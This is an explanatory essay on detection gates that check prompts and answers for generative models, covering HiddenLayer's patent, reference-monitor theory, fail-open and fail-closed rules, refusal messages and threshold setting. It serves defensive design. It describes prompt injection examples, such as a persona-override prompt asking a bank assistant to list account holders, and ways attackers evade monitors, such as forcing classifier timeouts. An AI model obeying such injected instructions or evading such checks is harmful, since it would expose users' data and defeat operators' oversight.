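# Detection gates for generative models: how their verdicts are acted on and where the gate should sit

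## The parts of the system and the path of one prompt

A detection gate for a generative model checks requests in transit. One program examines what a person has sent to the model or what the model has produced in reply, and another holds the traffic until the result allows it through. The examining program only outputs a score or a label. The software or people that receive it may then block the request, change it, pass it to a different model or act against the sender's account.

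Developers put such checks around their own models. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, lists six Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 up to Fable 5.1, with safety classifiers that can decline a request. Companies also filter what their staff send to models run by outside firms, because an employee who asks a chatbot to debug code may give confidential material to a third party. Cloudflare, which sells such filters, describes this risk in its post *Beyond the ban* (2025).

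### Prompts, tokens and the programs in between

A prompt is whatever a user or a program gives the model to respond to, usually text but sometimes images, audio or files. The model writes its answer in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. According to Anthropic, a token for Claude is roughly 3.5 English characters. Anthropic also explains that developers first train a language model to predict the next word from the text before it. The finished model works the same way. It computes one token, adds it to the text so far and computes the next, so an answer of 700 characters takes about two hundred steps. A service can stream the answer, sending the opening words to the user while the model is still computing the rest. Streaming makes answers harder to check, because the check must either run after the answer is complete or work on a fragment.

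An application programming interface, or API, is the agreed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets a response. When a bank builds an assistant on a rented model, the bank's software sends each customer's question to the model through the API and displays the response. On the web, every response also includes a numeric status, where 200 means success and 400 means the server rejected the request.

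A classifier is a program that sorts its input into classes, such as a spam filter. Classifiers for prompts and answers range in size from full language models down to linear probes. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes as input the main model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text) instead of the text.

A proxy is a server that relays traffic between two other machines, so whoever runs it can read, hold or alter what passes in either direction. Websites use a similar tool, the web application firewall, which inspects incoming traffic for known attack patterns and filters outgoing responses. *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, compares filtering an AI system's traffic to using this kind of firewall.

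### The patent and its first figure

US patent 12,248,883, HiddenLayer's *Generative artificial intelligence model prompt injection classifier*, describes how these pieces fit together. Prompt injection means text written to make a model misbehave. HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI systems in operation, filed the application on 14 March 2024 and received the patent on 11 March 2025. Arghire (2026) reports in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* that the company will spend new funding on securing AI coding agents.

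The patent is a good source for how to arrange the parts, but it gives no evidence of how well the arrangement works. It doesn't report the share of attacks caught, the delay, or the number of false positives, which are harmless requests that an analysis engine marks as harmful. HiddenLayer phrases most of the patent as what a component "can" do. In *Securing AI Through Patented Innovation*, a post on HiddenLayer's own site, Pearcy (2025) counts 25 granted patents and assures customers that they can rely on "tested, defensible innovations". That may be true of the products, but this patent reports no tests.

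Figure 1 shows two groups of servers. The model runs in the model environment. Analysis or remediation takes place in the monitoring environment, which another party, such as a security vendor, often controls. Client devices, meaning the laptops, phones or servers that send queries, reach the model through the proxy, which also connects over a network to the monitoring environment.

The monitoring environment contains two engines. The analysis engine examines a prompt, an answer or a proposed action, such as running a command, and outputs a determination. This can be a score, a label, a category or some combination of these. The remediation engine chooses or carries out the response to the determination.

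A consumer is any application or process that receives a determination. In Figure 1 the consumer is the remediation engine, but in another deployment it might be a program that only raises alerts. An external resource is a system or person outside both environments that receives a determination and can act on it, for example by blocking a user at the network level. External resources appear in several of the nine other arrangements that HiddenLayer draws, which differ mostly in where the engines run.

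The word "gate" comes from a passage on the patent's final figure, where HiddenLayer writes that the analysis engine can "act as a gatekeeper to the GenAI model" by informing a consuming application or process, which keeps malicious prompts out of the model and lets safe ones in. A gate, in this sense, is an analysis engine together with a consumer that holds traffic until a determination allows it through.

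### Two prompts on the same route

Suppose a bank sets up its customer assistant as in Figure 1. One customer asks which documents she needs to open a savings account. Someone else tells the assistant that it is now a database administrator with no restrictions and should list the ten newest account holders. HiddenLayer calls the second prompt a direct task deflection attack, in which the attacker gives the model a persona unrelated to its original purpose and directs it to do something its operator never intended.

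Both prompts go from a client device to the proxy, which does not yet forward them to the model. The proxy first sends the monitoring environment either the whole prompts or information about them, such as excerpts, extracted features or metadata. HiddenLayer leaves that choice open. The choice might matter a good deal to a bank, because the whole prompt contains the customer's own words and an outside firm may own the monitoring environment.

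The analysis engine then turns each prompt into numbers. HiddenLayer's version uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for sentences of similar meaning, as the input to a classifier. The engine's builders train the classifier beforehand on benign and malicious prompts. HiddenLayer names fairly ordinary methods for this, including logistic regression. In the simplest form, the classifier outputs one score, where a value close to 1 indicates a malicious prompt and a value close to 0 a benign one. As an invented example, the savings question might score 0.02 and the false administrator 0.97.

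Up to this point, the honest customer's prompt has followed the same path as the attack. The check adds overhead to every harmless request, and on most services nearly all requests will be harmless.

The determination for the savings question is benign, so the proxy forwards the prompt and the model answers it as it would have without any check. HiddenLayer's description of Figure 1 spells out only the message that stops a prompt. The patent's claims, which define the owner's exclusive rights, explicitly cover releasing a benign one. In claim 1, the determination goes to a consuming application or process to start a remediation action if the prompt is malicious and to let the prompt in if it is benign. The claim is narrower than the description around it, since it covers an analysis engine remote from the model, with at least two classifiers for different types of attack.

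The analysis engine passes its determination about the administrator prompt to the remediation engine, which sends data to the proxy, and the proxy blocks the prompt. The model never receives it and computes no tokens. HiddenLayer also lists other responses, including altering the prompt so that the model can safely process it.

For Figure 1, HiddenLayer does not specify what the sender of a blocked prompt sees. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter around the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts for its customers. When that filter blocks a prompt, the API call fails with status 400, and Microsoft advises the programmer to modify the prompt and try again.

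### The answer on its way out

The system can check the model's answer the same way it checks the prompt. The proxy holds the answer and sends it, or information about it, to the monitoring environment before anything reaches the client device. The analysis engine examines what the proxy sends, and the remediation engine can have the proxy block the answer or remove the sensitive parts.

Checking the output gives the bank another chance to catch the attack. An attacker might surround the request for account holders with enough innocent text that it gets a low score, and the model might then comply. A list of names and account numbers in the answer could be easier to recognise than the intent behind the prompt. HiddenLayer presents the output check partly as a check on the query. The engine assesses whether the query was malicious, using either the output alone or the input and output together.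 A classifier that judges a prompt and its answer together is called an exchange classifier.

Microsoft's filter also uses a set of classification models to check both the prompt and the completion (its word for the answer). When the filter removes an answer, a field in the API response gives content filtering as the reason the text ended, and the caller normally gets none of that answer's text unless they asked for streaming. Streaming sends segments as the model completes them, until the filter detects something, so the beginning of a filtered answer may already be on the user's screen. FINOS notes that a thorough check often needs the entire output first, which can cancel the benefit of streaming, while checking partial text may expose sensitive information before the filter finds it. Anthropic's classifiers can also decline a request partway through an answer, and Anthropic tells developers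 to discard any text that has already arrived.

### Trained refusals and logs

A user who gets a refusal cannot easily tell whether a gate was responsible, because developers also train models to decline harmful requests. In that case the model has already received the prompt, and it generates the refusal token by token like any other answer. Without a gate, no separate component can block a cleverly worded request if the training fails. An operator's written instructions to the model have the same problem. FINOS cautions that they are generally not a robust control, because attackers can often bypass them or trick the model into revealing them. A gate adds a second program that an attacker must get past, although it can also make mistakes.

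Programmers can tell the two kinds of refusal apart by the format of the response. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the response has "refusal" as its stop reason when a classifier intervenes during streaming, while a refusal from the model itself arrives as standard text. Earlier, in a June 2026 guide to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gave both kinds the same stop reason, and programmers had to check another field to learn which classifier had blocked the request.

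Anthropic offers an automatic retry on a less capable fallback model, but only when a safety classifier declines the request. If the requested model itself refuses, there is no retry.

Microsoft runs filters on prompts and also reviews logged traffic afterwards. The filters, which Microsoft now calls guardrails, operate synchronously, while the service is processing the prompt. The later review, called abuse monitoring, looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of the terms of use. When its algorithms find such signs, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, usually by AI models, and by authorised employees where necessary. This review cannot withdraw an answer that the user already has, but Microsoft can throttle or suspend an account after severe or repeated abuse.

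Some attacks are visible only in a log. FINOS gives the example of coordinated attempts to overload a service, which operators may detect only by analysing the recorded traffic statistically. An analysis engine that examines one prompt at a time could clear every request in such an attack.

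## What makes a detector a gate

A proxy can run a classifier on every prompt it holds, and an auditor can run the same classifier on last week's logs. Both get the same scores, but only the proxy can keep a prompt away from the model. Whether a detector belongs to a gate therefore depends on how its operator has connected it to everything else. Four conditions have to hold:

- All traffic to the model passes through the check.
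- The determination arrives before the effect it should prevent.
- The consumer has to obey the determination.
- A missing determination has a meaning that the operator fixed in advance.

HiddenLayer's patent does not require all four. Some of the consumers it describes only flag a malicious prompt for quality assurance, and it gives no rule for a proxy that waits for a determination and never receives one. Older work on computer security is stricter and explains why.

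### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's view of what this would require. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write a program that took control of the machine. Guards and encrypted lines don't protect against someone who already has access. The user of a public chatbot is in a similar position, since anyone can type whatever they like into it.

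Anderson proposed the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The list can be drawn as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" in the cells. The hardware and software that do the checking must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough that their analysis and testing can be shown to be complete.

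Anderson requires the check to run on every access because, if an operator suspends it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The mechanism must be small enough to verify because it is the system's security, and there is no basis for certifying the system unless someone can establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases.

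Anderson applied this to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own part of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that limit switched off, so the check did not run on every access. The whole operating system could not serve as the checking mechanism either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several teams of testers had already broken into it.

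### Deciding and enforcing

Anderson's monitor both decides and enforces. Network engineers later split these jobs between separate components, which is closer to how a gate for a model works. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) describes this split for internet routers that reserve bandwidth for particular users. A policy enforcement point in the router receives each request for bandwidth, gets a decision on it from a policy decision point, often on another machine, and must then carry out that decision.

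It must also seek a decision on every request, even one that contains none of the information the policies refer to. Otherwise a sender could avoid the policy by leaving a field blank. A gate for a model needs the same rule. If the analysis engine can process only text and someone sends only an image, the proxy must still query the engine, and the operator must decide how to handle a prompt the engine can't read.

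*Zero Trust Architecture*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work among three components. A policy engine decides whether to grant access. A policy administrator carries out the decision by sending commands to an enforcement point, which opens or closes the connection. In the patent's first figure, the analysis engine, the remediation engine and the proxy have roughly these roles. The match is imperfect because NIST's policy engine grants or denies access, while an analysis engine may only produce a score, such as 0.6, which another component then has to turn into a decision.

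NIST also says that nobody should be able to reach a protected resource without going through an enforcement point, and that an enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its own place in the traffic. It compares this to an airport checkpoint, where everyone who has passed through to the boarding area counts as trusted. Similarly, if a gate checks only prompts and the model fetches a web page after the prompt has passed, the text of that page reaches the model unchecked.

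### Four awkward cases

Suppose the bank from the earlier example sends all its customer chats through the proxy. Another team at the bank writes a nightly job that summarises customers' emails, and the job calls the same model directly with its own API key. By Anderson's argument, exempting the job from the gate makes it part of the security apparatus, so the bank would have to verify it as carefully as the gate, even though the team might reasonably say that the job is internal and does nothing dangerous. The exemption is a poor choice because the emails come from outside and any of them could contain an injected instruction.

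The bank can close this route by storing the API key only in the proxy and blocking direct connections from its network to the model's provider. It cannot do much about an employee who pastes the same email into a chatbot on a personal phone, so it has no gate for that traffic, however good its classifier is.

Timing is harder to judge, because the same verdict can be early for one effect and late for another. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a check for AI coding agents, which are programs in which a language model writes and runs code for a developer. The check looks for passwords, personal data and confidential business information in the developer's prompt before the coding model receives it. Its purpose is to prevent disclosure, so checking the model's answer would be too late, even if the developer never saw that answer. In the tests, however, the classifier ran on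 Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, so the prompt left the developer's machine before there was a verdict. A company using this set-up would have to trust Amazon with the data it wants to protect.

A detector whose verdict arrives after the model has answered only produces a record of that exchange, but it can still act as a gate for the user's later traffic if the verdict leads to a block that takes effect before that traffic arrives. For example, Microsoft's abuse monitoring can lead to a suspended account, and one of HiddenLayer's external resources can block a user.

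Yavatkar and colleagues let the decision point change an earlier decision and notify the enforcement point. That works for bandwidth because a router can cancel a reservation that is still active, but an answer can't be withdrawn once a customer has read it.

The check can sometimes finish after the model starts. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds the effects of an AI agent's actions in a staging area and validates them just before they become final. A monitor that can only release or refuse has to decide when the agent proposes an action. It often has too little information at that point, so it will either refuse legitimate work or release attacks. Holding the effects gives the monitor more time, but it must notify the agent of any refusal. Otherwise the agent might carry on as if, say, a blocked email had been sent.

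A chatbot's operator could use the same idea and let the model compute an answer while the analysis engine is still examining the prompt, as long as the proxy holds the answer until the verdict arrives. This protects the reader of the answer, but it doesn't help a company that wants to keep the prompt from reaching the model at all.

An analysis engine that scores every prompt within a tenth of a second is not a gate if it writes the scores to a database that no program or person reads. The false administrator from the bank example would still get his answer. An operator may have good reasons to run an engine this way for a while, for example to count how many harmless prompts it would have blocked, but during that time the engine is only a measuring instrument.

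A consumer that reads the score but may ignore it is not much better. If the bank's programmers can log a score of 0.97 and forward the prompt anyway, the protection depends on what they decide when they are busy. The code has to enforce the obligation, so that the proxy forwards a prompt only after it receives permission.

The consumer can also be a person. The detector is a gate, though a slow one, if a prompt waits until a reviewer has cleared it, but an alarm if the prompt goes through while the reviewer gets an email. This distinction affects published figures, such as Park and colleagues' count of how many sensitive prompts their check stops. They include prompts marked for review as well as those blocked, which is fair only if the software holds the marked prompts until someone has looked at them.

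The bank could let a security officer release a blocked prompt without breaking the rule, because the release would be a new decision that the proxy would enforce like any other. But a switch that let the application skip the check would break the rule.

### The limits of a learned classifier

If the bank meets all four conditions, it can show that a prompt reaches the model only when the analysis engine has cleared it or the failure rule has let it through, though it cannot rule out that some of those prompts are malicious.

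Anderson's reference monitor looks up written permissions, but no one can write a full list of the prompts to refuse. A classifier instead learns from examples what malicious text tends to look like and estimates whether a prompt fits. It does not meet the verification requirement because there is no table to check its verdicts against.

Size makes this worse, although it is not the root of the problem. The main classifier in PolicyGuard is a language model with 20 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is far larger than the operating system that Anderson thought too big to verify. A linear probe may be small enough for an engineer to check all its arithmetic, but its inputs come from inside a very large model, and checking the arithmetic does not show whether the verdict is right.

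Testing can't fill the gap. Park and colleagues first ran their finished classifier on 217 prompts that the person who wrote its instructions had never seen, and it got every one right. On a later, larger test of 927 prompts, it missed 13 of the 368 it should have stopped, about 3.5%, and wrongly stopped 17 harmless ones. The researchers sensibly treat the larger test as the realistic estimate.

A perfect score on 217 prompts is not strong evidence that a classifier is perfect. Even if all 217 had been harmful, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, and attackers will look for prompts that don't.

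Anderson made a similar point about "tiger teams", the groups that organisations hired to break into their own systems. Such a team can find flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security is still unknown.

A learned classifier can only partly meet the requirement against tampering. Its operator can run it on separate servers, where users and the main model cannot change its code or settings. This is an advantage over putting the rules in the main model's prompt. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats AI agents as a kind of operating system, a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, so that text can override it. The study adds that moving the check outside the model is not enough, because a second model acting as the monitor still reads text the agent controls.

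An attacker who uses prompt injection to get the wrong verdict from a classifier achieves the same result as if he had changed its code. PolicyGuard tells its classifier never to follow instructions inside the prompt it is judging, but the paper acknowledges that injection remains an open concern.

Some newer agent designs avoid the problem by using no learned judgement in the check. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a proxy called ARM, which sits between an agent and its tools, applies fixed rules to every tool call, and blocks the call if any layer of rules denies it. The paper claims that ARM has all three of Anderson's properties, but full coverage depends on the assumption that the agent has no other route to its tools. The verifiability claim is that engineers can analyse and test each layer separately, which is less than the complete testing Anderson asked for.

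*Tether* (2026) goes further with a policy engine written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The verified policy compiles directly into the running monitor. The paper contrasts this with the many commercial agents that use a second language model to review each command.

Fixed rules suit questions such as whether a command may send a certain file to a certain address, though even there Tether lists the unclear meaning of many commands among its main difficulties. Fixed rules are much less suited to judging whether a paragraph from a bank customer is an honest question or a trick, and most prompts to a chatbot are paragraphs.

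*The Same Zero* (2026) argues that two defences can both let no attacks through in a test and still deserve different levels of trust. Its scale runs from verdicts that rest on a language model's own declaration, at the bottom, to guarantees backed by a theorem. One system, which checks whether text is properly attributed to its sources, dropped to the lowest level because a language model produced the verdict from start to finish. The scale has been tested on only ten predictions about how systems would behave, a sample the paper admits is small.

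On that scale, any gate that uses a language model as its judge starts at the lowest level. This seems right as a measure of guarantees, but stopping 355 of 368 sensitive prompts is still very useful to a company that would otherwise stop none.

The reference monitor remains a good standard for every part of the gate except the classifier. The proxy code that holds a prompt, requests a verdict and forwards the prompt only if it is allowed can be short enough for a person to check line by line. The operator can also prevent tampering and close other routes to the model. These protections work the same whether the verdicts come from a table or a neural network. For the classifier, the operator has to settle for measured error rates.

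### NCC Group's gatekeeper

The security company NCC Group uses the word "gatekeeper" for a different design. In *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, Brauchler describes it as ordinary backend code that keeps two instances of a model apart. Only the first instance, which talks to the user, can perform sensitive operations, and only the second reads untrusted text.

In his example, a user of an online shop asks for a summary of a product's reviews. The backend code gives the reviews to the second instance, combines the summary with the first instance's output, and shows the user the result. In later turns, the first instance receives only a placeholder in place of the summary. A malicious review can therefore spoil the summary, but it cannot make the shop's assistant buy anything.

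Nothing in this design scores a prompt or produces a verdict. Brauchler thinks trying to stop prompt injection is the wrong approach. He also says developers should never use language models to validate language model output, because attackers can manipulate the validator too.

His advice is persuasive when the danger comes from the actions a model can take. An assistant with no access to other people's accounts is probably the surest defence against the bank's false administrator. The advice helps less when the text itself is the harm, as with instructions for making a weapon. Removing the model's functions doesn't prevent that harm, so an operator who wants to stop the answer has to recognise it.

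### When no determination arrives

Sooner or later the analysis engine will crash, lose its network connection or take too long. The gate fails open if the proxy then lets the request through, and fails closed if the proxy stops it. If the designers never chose between the two, the gate will still do one or the other, depending on how someone wrote the error handling.

The older literature mostly leaves the operator to choose whether requests pass or stop when a decision point fails. Yavatkar and colleagues require provisions for such a failure but don't say which to choose. NIST warns that work suffers when people cannot reach an enforcement point, or when that point cannot reach the policy engine, and recommends enough capacity to handle the load. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, come closer to an answer with their principle of fail-safe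 defaults, "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Under that principle, a request stops if no decision arrives.

PolicyGuard follows the same principle and spells out the cases. It blocks the prompt in each of these situations:

- The classifier has not replied within a set time, by default 10 seconds.
- The reply is not in the agreed format or contains no recognised decision.
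- The call to the classifier fails because of a network fault, a login error or an outage.
- The classifier returns a decision value that the software does not know.

Park and colleagues reason that if the check misses a password, the exposure can't be undone, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences the developer.

The time limit matters because, without one, a late determination looks the same as a missing one. In the larger test, half the replies came within 0.67 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, so the 10-second limit is fairly generous. A 2.4-second limit would have blocked about one prompt in twenty only because the reply was slow.

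Badly formatted replies were a bigger problem in practice. Of the 927 replies, 93 were not valid in the agreed format, and the software recovered a decision from them by reading them more loosely. If the researchers had applied their rule strictly, PolicyGuard would have blocked all 93, about a tenth of the test, whatever the prompts contained. The published false-positive rate of 3.0% therefore depends on the recovery step, and anyone who copies the rule without it should expect many more complaints.

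The cost of each choice is easy to estimate. Suppose the model is available 99.9% of the time, the gate is also available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently. If the gate fails closed, users get an answer only when both are working, which is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8% of the time. If the gate fails open, users get an answer whenever the model is working, but 0.999 × 0.001 of all requests go through unchecked. For a million requests spread evenly over time, and leaving aside those that the gate blocks on purpose, the result is:

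| | Fail closed | Fail open |
|---|---|---|
| Served after a check | 998,001 | 998,001 |
| Served without a check | 0 | 999 |
| Not served | 1,999 | 1,000 |

Failing closed adds about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. If the gate were available only 99% of the time, failing closed would lower the service's availability to 98.9%, and failing open would leave nearly 10,000 requests per million unchecked. If the gate and the model run on the same servers and always fail together, the choice hardly matters, because the model is down whenever the gate is.

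If one request in a hundred is harmful, a million requests include 10,000 harmful ones. A classifier that misses 3.5% of them, as PolicyGuard's did, lets through about 350 while working normally. If the gate fails open on a thousand requests during outages, about ten more harmful ones get through. On these assumptions, an operator who wants fewer harmful requests to get through should improve the classifier before addressing outages.

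The most important assumption here is that outages are unrelated to what people send, and attackers can make it false. Someone who finds that very long prompts make the analysis engine time out can attach a long text to every attack, and a gate that fails open will let them all through. Someone who can overload the engine with traffic can open that gate for everybody. Failing closed prevents this, but the same flood of traffic then shuts down the service for honest users. A company choosing between the two has to consider which outcome an attacker would prefer.

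It also takes longer to notice that a gate has failed open than that it has failed closed. Users complain within minutes if a gate fails closed, but everything appears to work when it fails open, perhaps for weeks. An operator who chooses to fail open should therefore count unchecked requests, raise an alarm when the number climbs, and run the classifier over them once it is working again. The late check won't undo any harm, but it will find the accounts responsible.

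Failing closed is right when one missed request could do serious or irreversible damage and an interruption is tolerable. This covers leaked passwords, agents that can move money or delete files, and models that could give real help with a weapon. Failing open makes sense when a harmful answer would do little damage, when other protections remain in place, or when the interruption is itself dangerous, as it might be for a service that helps hospital staff find emergency procedures.

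One deployment can use both rules. While the bank's analysis engine is down, the assistant could keep explaining which documents a customer needs for a savings account, using only public information. Requests that touch account records would have to wait. This is safe only if the proxy cuts off the assistant's access to the records until the engine is back. The proxy cannot sort requests by what they appear to ask for, because that would take a classifier, and the classifier has failed.

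## What a determination says and how a threshold turns it into a decision

The proxy can act only on what a determination contains. HiddenLayer leaves the format open and mentions both instructions and scores. The proxy can follow an instruction to block directly, but a score requires someone to first choose a threshold above which the proxy blocks. That threshold determines how many attacks get through and how many honest customers the gate turns away.

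### Scores, labels, categories and explanations

A score between 0 and 1 gives the consumer the most freedom in how to act on it. The bank can rank prompts by score so that its reviewers start with the most suspicious, and it can set one threshold for logging a prompt and a higher one for blocking it.

A binary label usually comes from applying a threshold to a score. With a threshold of 0.5, prompts that scored 0.51 and 0.99 both get the label "malicious". The bank can't recover the scores from the labels, so it can't test a stricter threshold on last month's traffic or pick out borderline prompts for a person to read.

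Sending those close calls to a person can greatly reduce errors on the rest. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its own decision. If a person handles the half of the items Gemma-2-9B was least confident about, the error rate on the rest falls from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo-2-7B it falls only from about 32% to 24.7%, because that model's confidence is a poorer guide to its mistakes. OpenAI's API doesn't expose these probabilities for gpt-5.4-mini, so users get only the verdict and any statement of confidence in the model's reply.

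A severity level should describe how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is. The bank may be 90% sure that one person wants a rude poem and only 10% sure that another is after account numbers, and still prefer to block the second person. HiddenLayer's example levels (malicious, suspicious, unknown and benign) mix severity with likelihood, since "suspicious" describes the engine's certainty. "Unknown" is still useful because it lets the engine report that it could not classify a prompt, and the operator can then apply the same rule as for a missing determination.

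A category lets the consumer fit the response to the problem. HiddenLayer lists seven types of attack, including the special case attack, which scatters odd characters through a prompt, and the encryption attack, which gives the model an encrypted request and the method for decrypting it. Stripping out the odd characters might make the first kind safe to process, but it would not stop the second. Claim 1 of the patent requires the response to depend on the type of attack. To save computation, HiddenLayer suggests running a lightweight binary classifier first and using the more compute-intensive classifier to sort only the prompts that the first one marks as malicious.

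Explanations mainly help human reviewers, who can overrule a verdict faster when they see which words led to it. But an explanation may be wrong even when the verdict is right. For example, an engine might flag the false administrator's prompt only because it contains the word "database". *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrail models, therefore scores the label and the supporting evidence separately, for the prompt, the model's reasoning and the final answer.

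### Two real messages

Anthropic documents a complete refusal from Claude Fable 5. These are the parts that matter to a program that receives it:

| Part of the message | Value in the example | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP status | 200 | Do not treat the refusal as a failed call |
| `content` | empty | There is no answer to display |
| `stop_reason` | `refusal` | Check this field on every response |
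| `category` | `cyber` | Choose the next step |
| `explanation` | one sentence | Display it, but do not parse it |
| `usage` | 412 tokens in, 0 out | Read the size of the request, not the price |

A program that checks only the status will treat this message as an answer and show the user an empty box. The explanation in the example reads "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm". Anthropic warns that this text is not stable, so a search for the word "cyber" could stop working without notice.

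The category can be null, and then the explanation is null too. A null category means that the refusal fits none of the named categories. It is still a refusal, and no category will follow later. A program also needs a default for categories its author has never seen, because the list can grow. In June 2026 Anthropic listed four categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. It has since added a fifth, for general harms.

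Two of these categories are poor evidence that the sender is dangerous. Helping to build a competing model breaks Anthropic's commercial terms, and a developer can trigger the reasoning category just by asking for a "reasoning" field in the output. A company that reported every refused employee to its security team would waste much of that team's time.

The category now also affects the bill. In June, Anthropic didn't charge for a refusal that came before any output. It now charges for these refusals in the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories, where it measures low volumes of false positives, and says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The caller can retry on another model, but the message doesn't include a score, so the caller can't tell how far the request was over the threshold.

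PolicyGuard, the check for coding agents, returns a much shorter message with two fields. `decision` is ALLOW, BLOCK or REVIEW, and `categories` is a list drawn from eight names, such as AUTH_SECRET for passwords and keys. The list is empty when the decision is ALLOW. Park and colleagues instruct the classifier to return REVIEW when a prompt's sensitivity depends on missing context. This is more informative than a middling score, which could mean either that the engine lacks context or that the prompt is borderline. The classifier returned REVIEW for fewer than 2% of prompts.

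PolicyGuard has no numerical threshold either. The boundary depends on the wording of its policy, under which the classifier should block content that "clearly contains" live secrets. An operator who wants a stricter gate has to edit the text and test it again, and the results can be surprising. Park and colleagues unintentionally made the gate more lenient when they put the same policy into JSON, a structured data format. The share of sensitive prompts that the classifier stopped fell from 96.5% to 92.7%, and the false-positive rate fell from 3.0% to 1.3%.

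### Is a refusal a result or a fault?

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation receives the error code `cyber_policy` if OpenAI has temporarily revoked its access after suspicious activity. For organisations whose data OpenAI does not retain, a single suspicious request can produce the same code. The code can therefore refer to one request or to the organisation's whole access, and a program needs to respond differently to each.

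The argument for returning an error is that programmers can hardly overlook it. Most programs stop when a call fails, but a careless one may pass on an empty message as if it were an answer. Microsoft also returns an error for blocked prompts, with status 400.

The argument against returning refusals as errors is that many programs automatically repeat a failed call, assuming the network was at fault. Repeating a refused request is usually pointless, and at OpenAI it might be harmful, if each attempt adds to the suspicious activity that can lead to a customer losing access. Also, if the count of failed calls includes refusals, the operator can't tell from it whether the gate was stopping attacks or was broken.

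Anthropic's format seems better for a verdict on one request, because the check has worked and produced a result. An error suits cases where the check returns no determination or the account is suspended. Streaming limits the choice because the server sends the status before the first words of the answer, so it has already reported success by the time the gate stops a reply halfway. In that case, OpenAI sends the error among the stream's other events.

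### The threshold rule

When the engine supplies a score, the right threshold depends on how harmful each of the two kinds of mistake is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the rule for setting it, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives that rule in a few steps.

Let *p* be the probability that a prompt is harmful. Blocking a harmless prompt costs C_false, letting a harmful one through costs C_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are:

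- (1 − *p*) × C_false for blocking, because the prompt is harmless with probability 1 − *p*.
- *p* × C_miss for letting the prompt through.

Blocking is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_false is less than *p* × C_miss. Adding *p* × C_false to both sides gives C_false < *p* × (C_false + C_miss), so the proxy should block when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. The operator needs to know only this ratio, not how bad each mistake is on its own. If every block has a downside, such as the cost of paying a reviewer to read the prompt, the rule still works when each mistake is measured by how much worse it is than the correct decision.

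At a threshold of 0.01, the gate blocks a prompt that is 98% likely to be harmless. This is intended, because letting a harmful prompt through is considered much worse than blocking a harmless one. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that may reasonably refuse a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

How bad each error is also depends on the prompt, which is a good reason to send a category along with the score. The bank might judge a miss to be 999 times as bad as a false alarm for prompts about account records, and 9 times as bad for rude language. The thresholds would then be 0.001 and 0.1.

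We can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask a person. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 99 and a review 0.5, and the reviewer is always right. Review has a lower expected loss than letting the prompt through when 99*p* is more than 0.5, and a lower expected loss than blocking when 1 − *p* is more than 0.5. The proxy should then release prompts with *p* below about 0.005, block those above 0.5 and send the rest to the reviewer, which it can't do if it receives only a yes or no.

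Many developers use 0.5, which the rule supports only if both mistakes are equally serious. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that two widely used safety classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their highest F1 at a threshold of about 0.1. F1 combines precision, the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful prompts that the gate blocks. It doesn't account for how serious a miss is. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found the best F1 for its filter at 0.60, but notes that this threshold may not give the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable refusal rate.

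*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two other methods to set the threshold. The first, the Youden index, picks the threshold that maximizes the sum of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts released. It doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is or how rare harmful prompts are. The second sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, which guarantees no misses among those examples but not among new ones. If 100 harmful examples are used to set the threshold, the next example of the same kind has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below it.

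### Calibrated scores

The threshold rule requires the score to be a real probability, so about one in a hundred prompts that score 0.01 should be harmful. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies in this way.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, names expected calibration error, or ECE, as the most common measure. To compute it, a tester sorts the decisions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

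ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |accuracy_*b* − confidence_*b*|,

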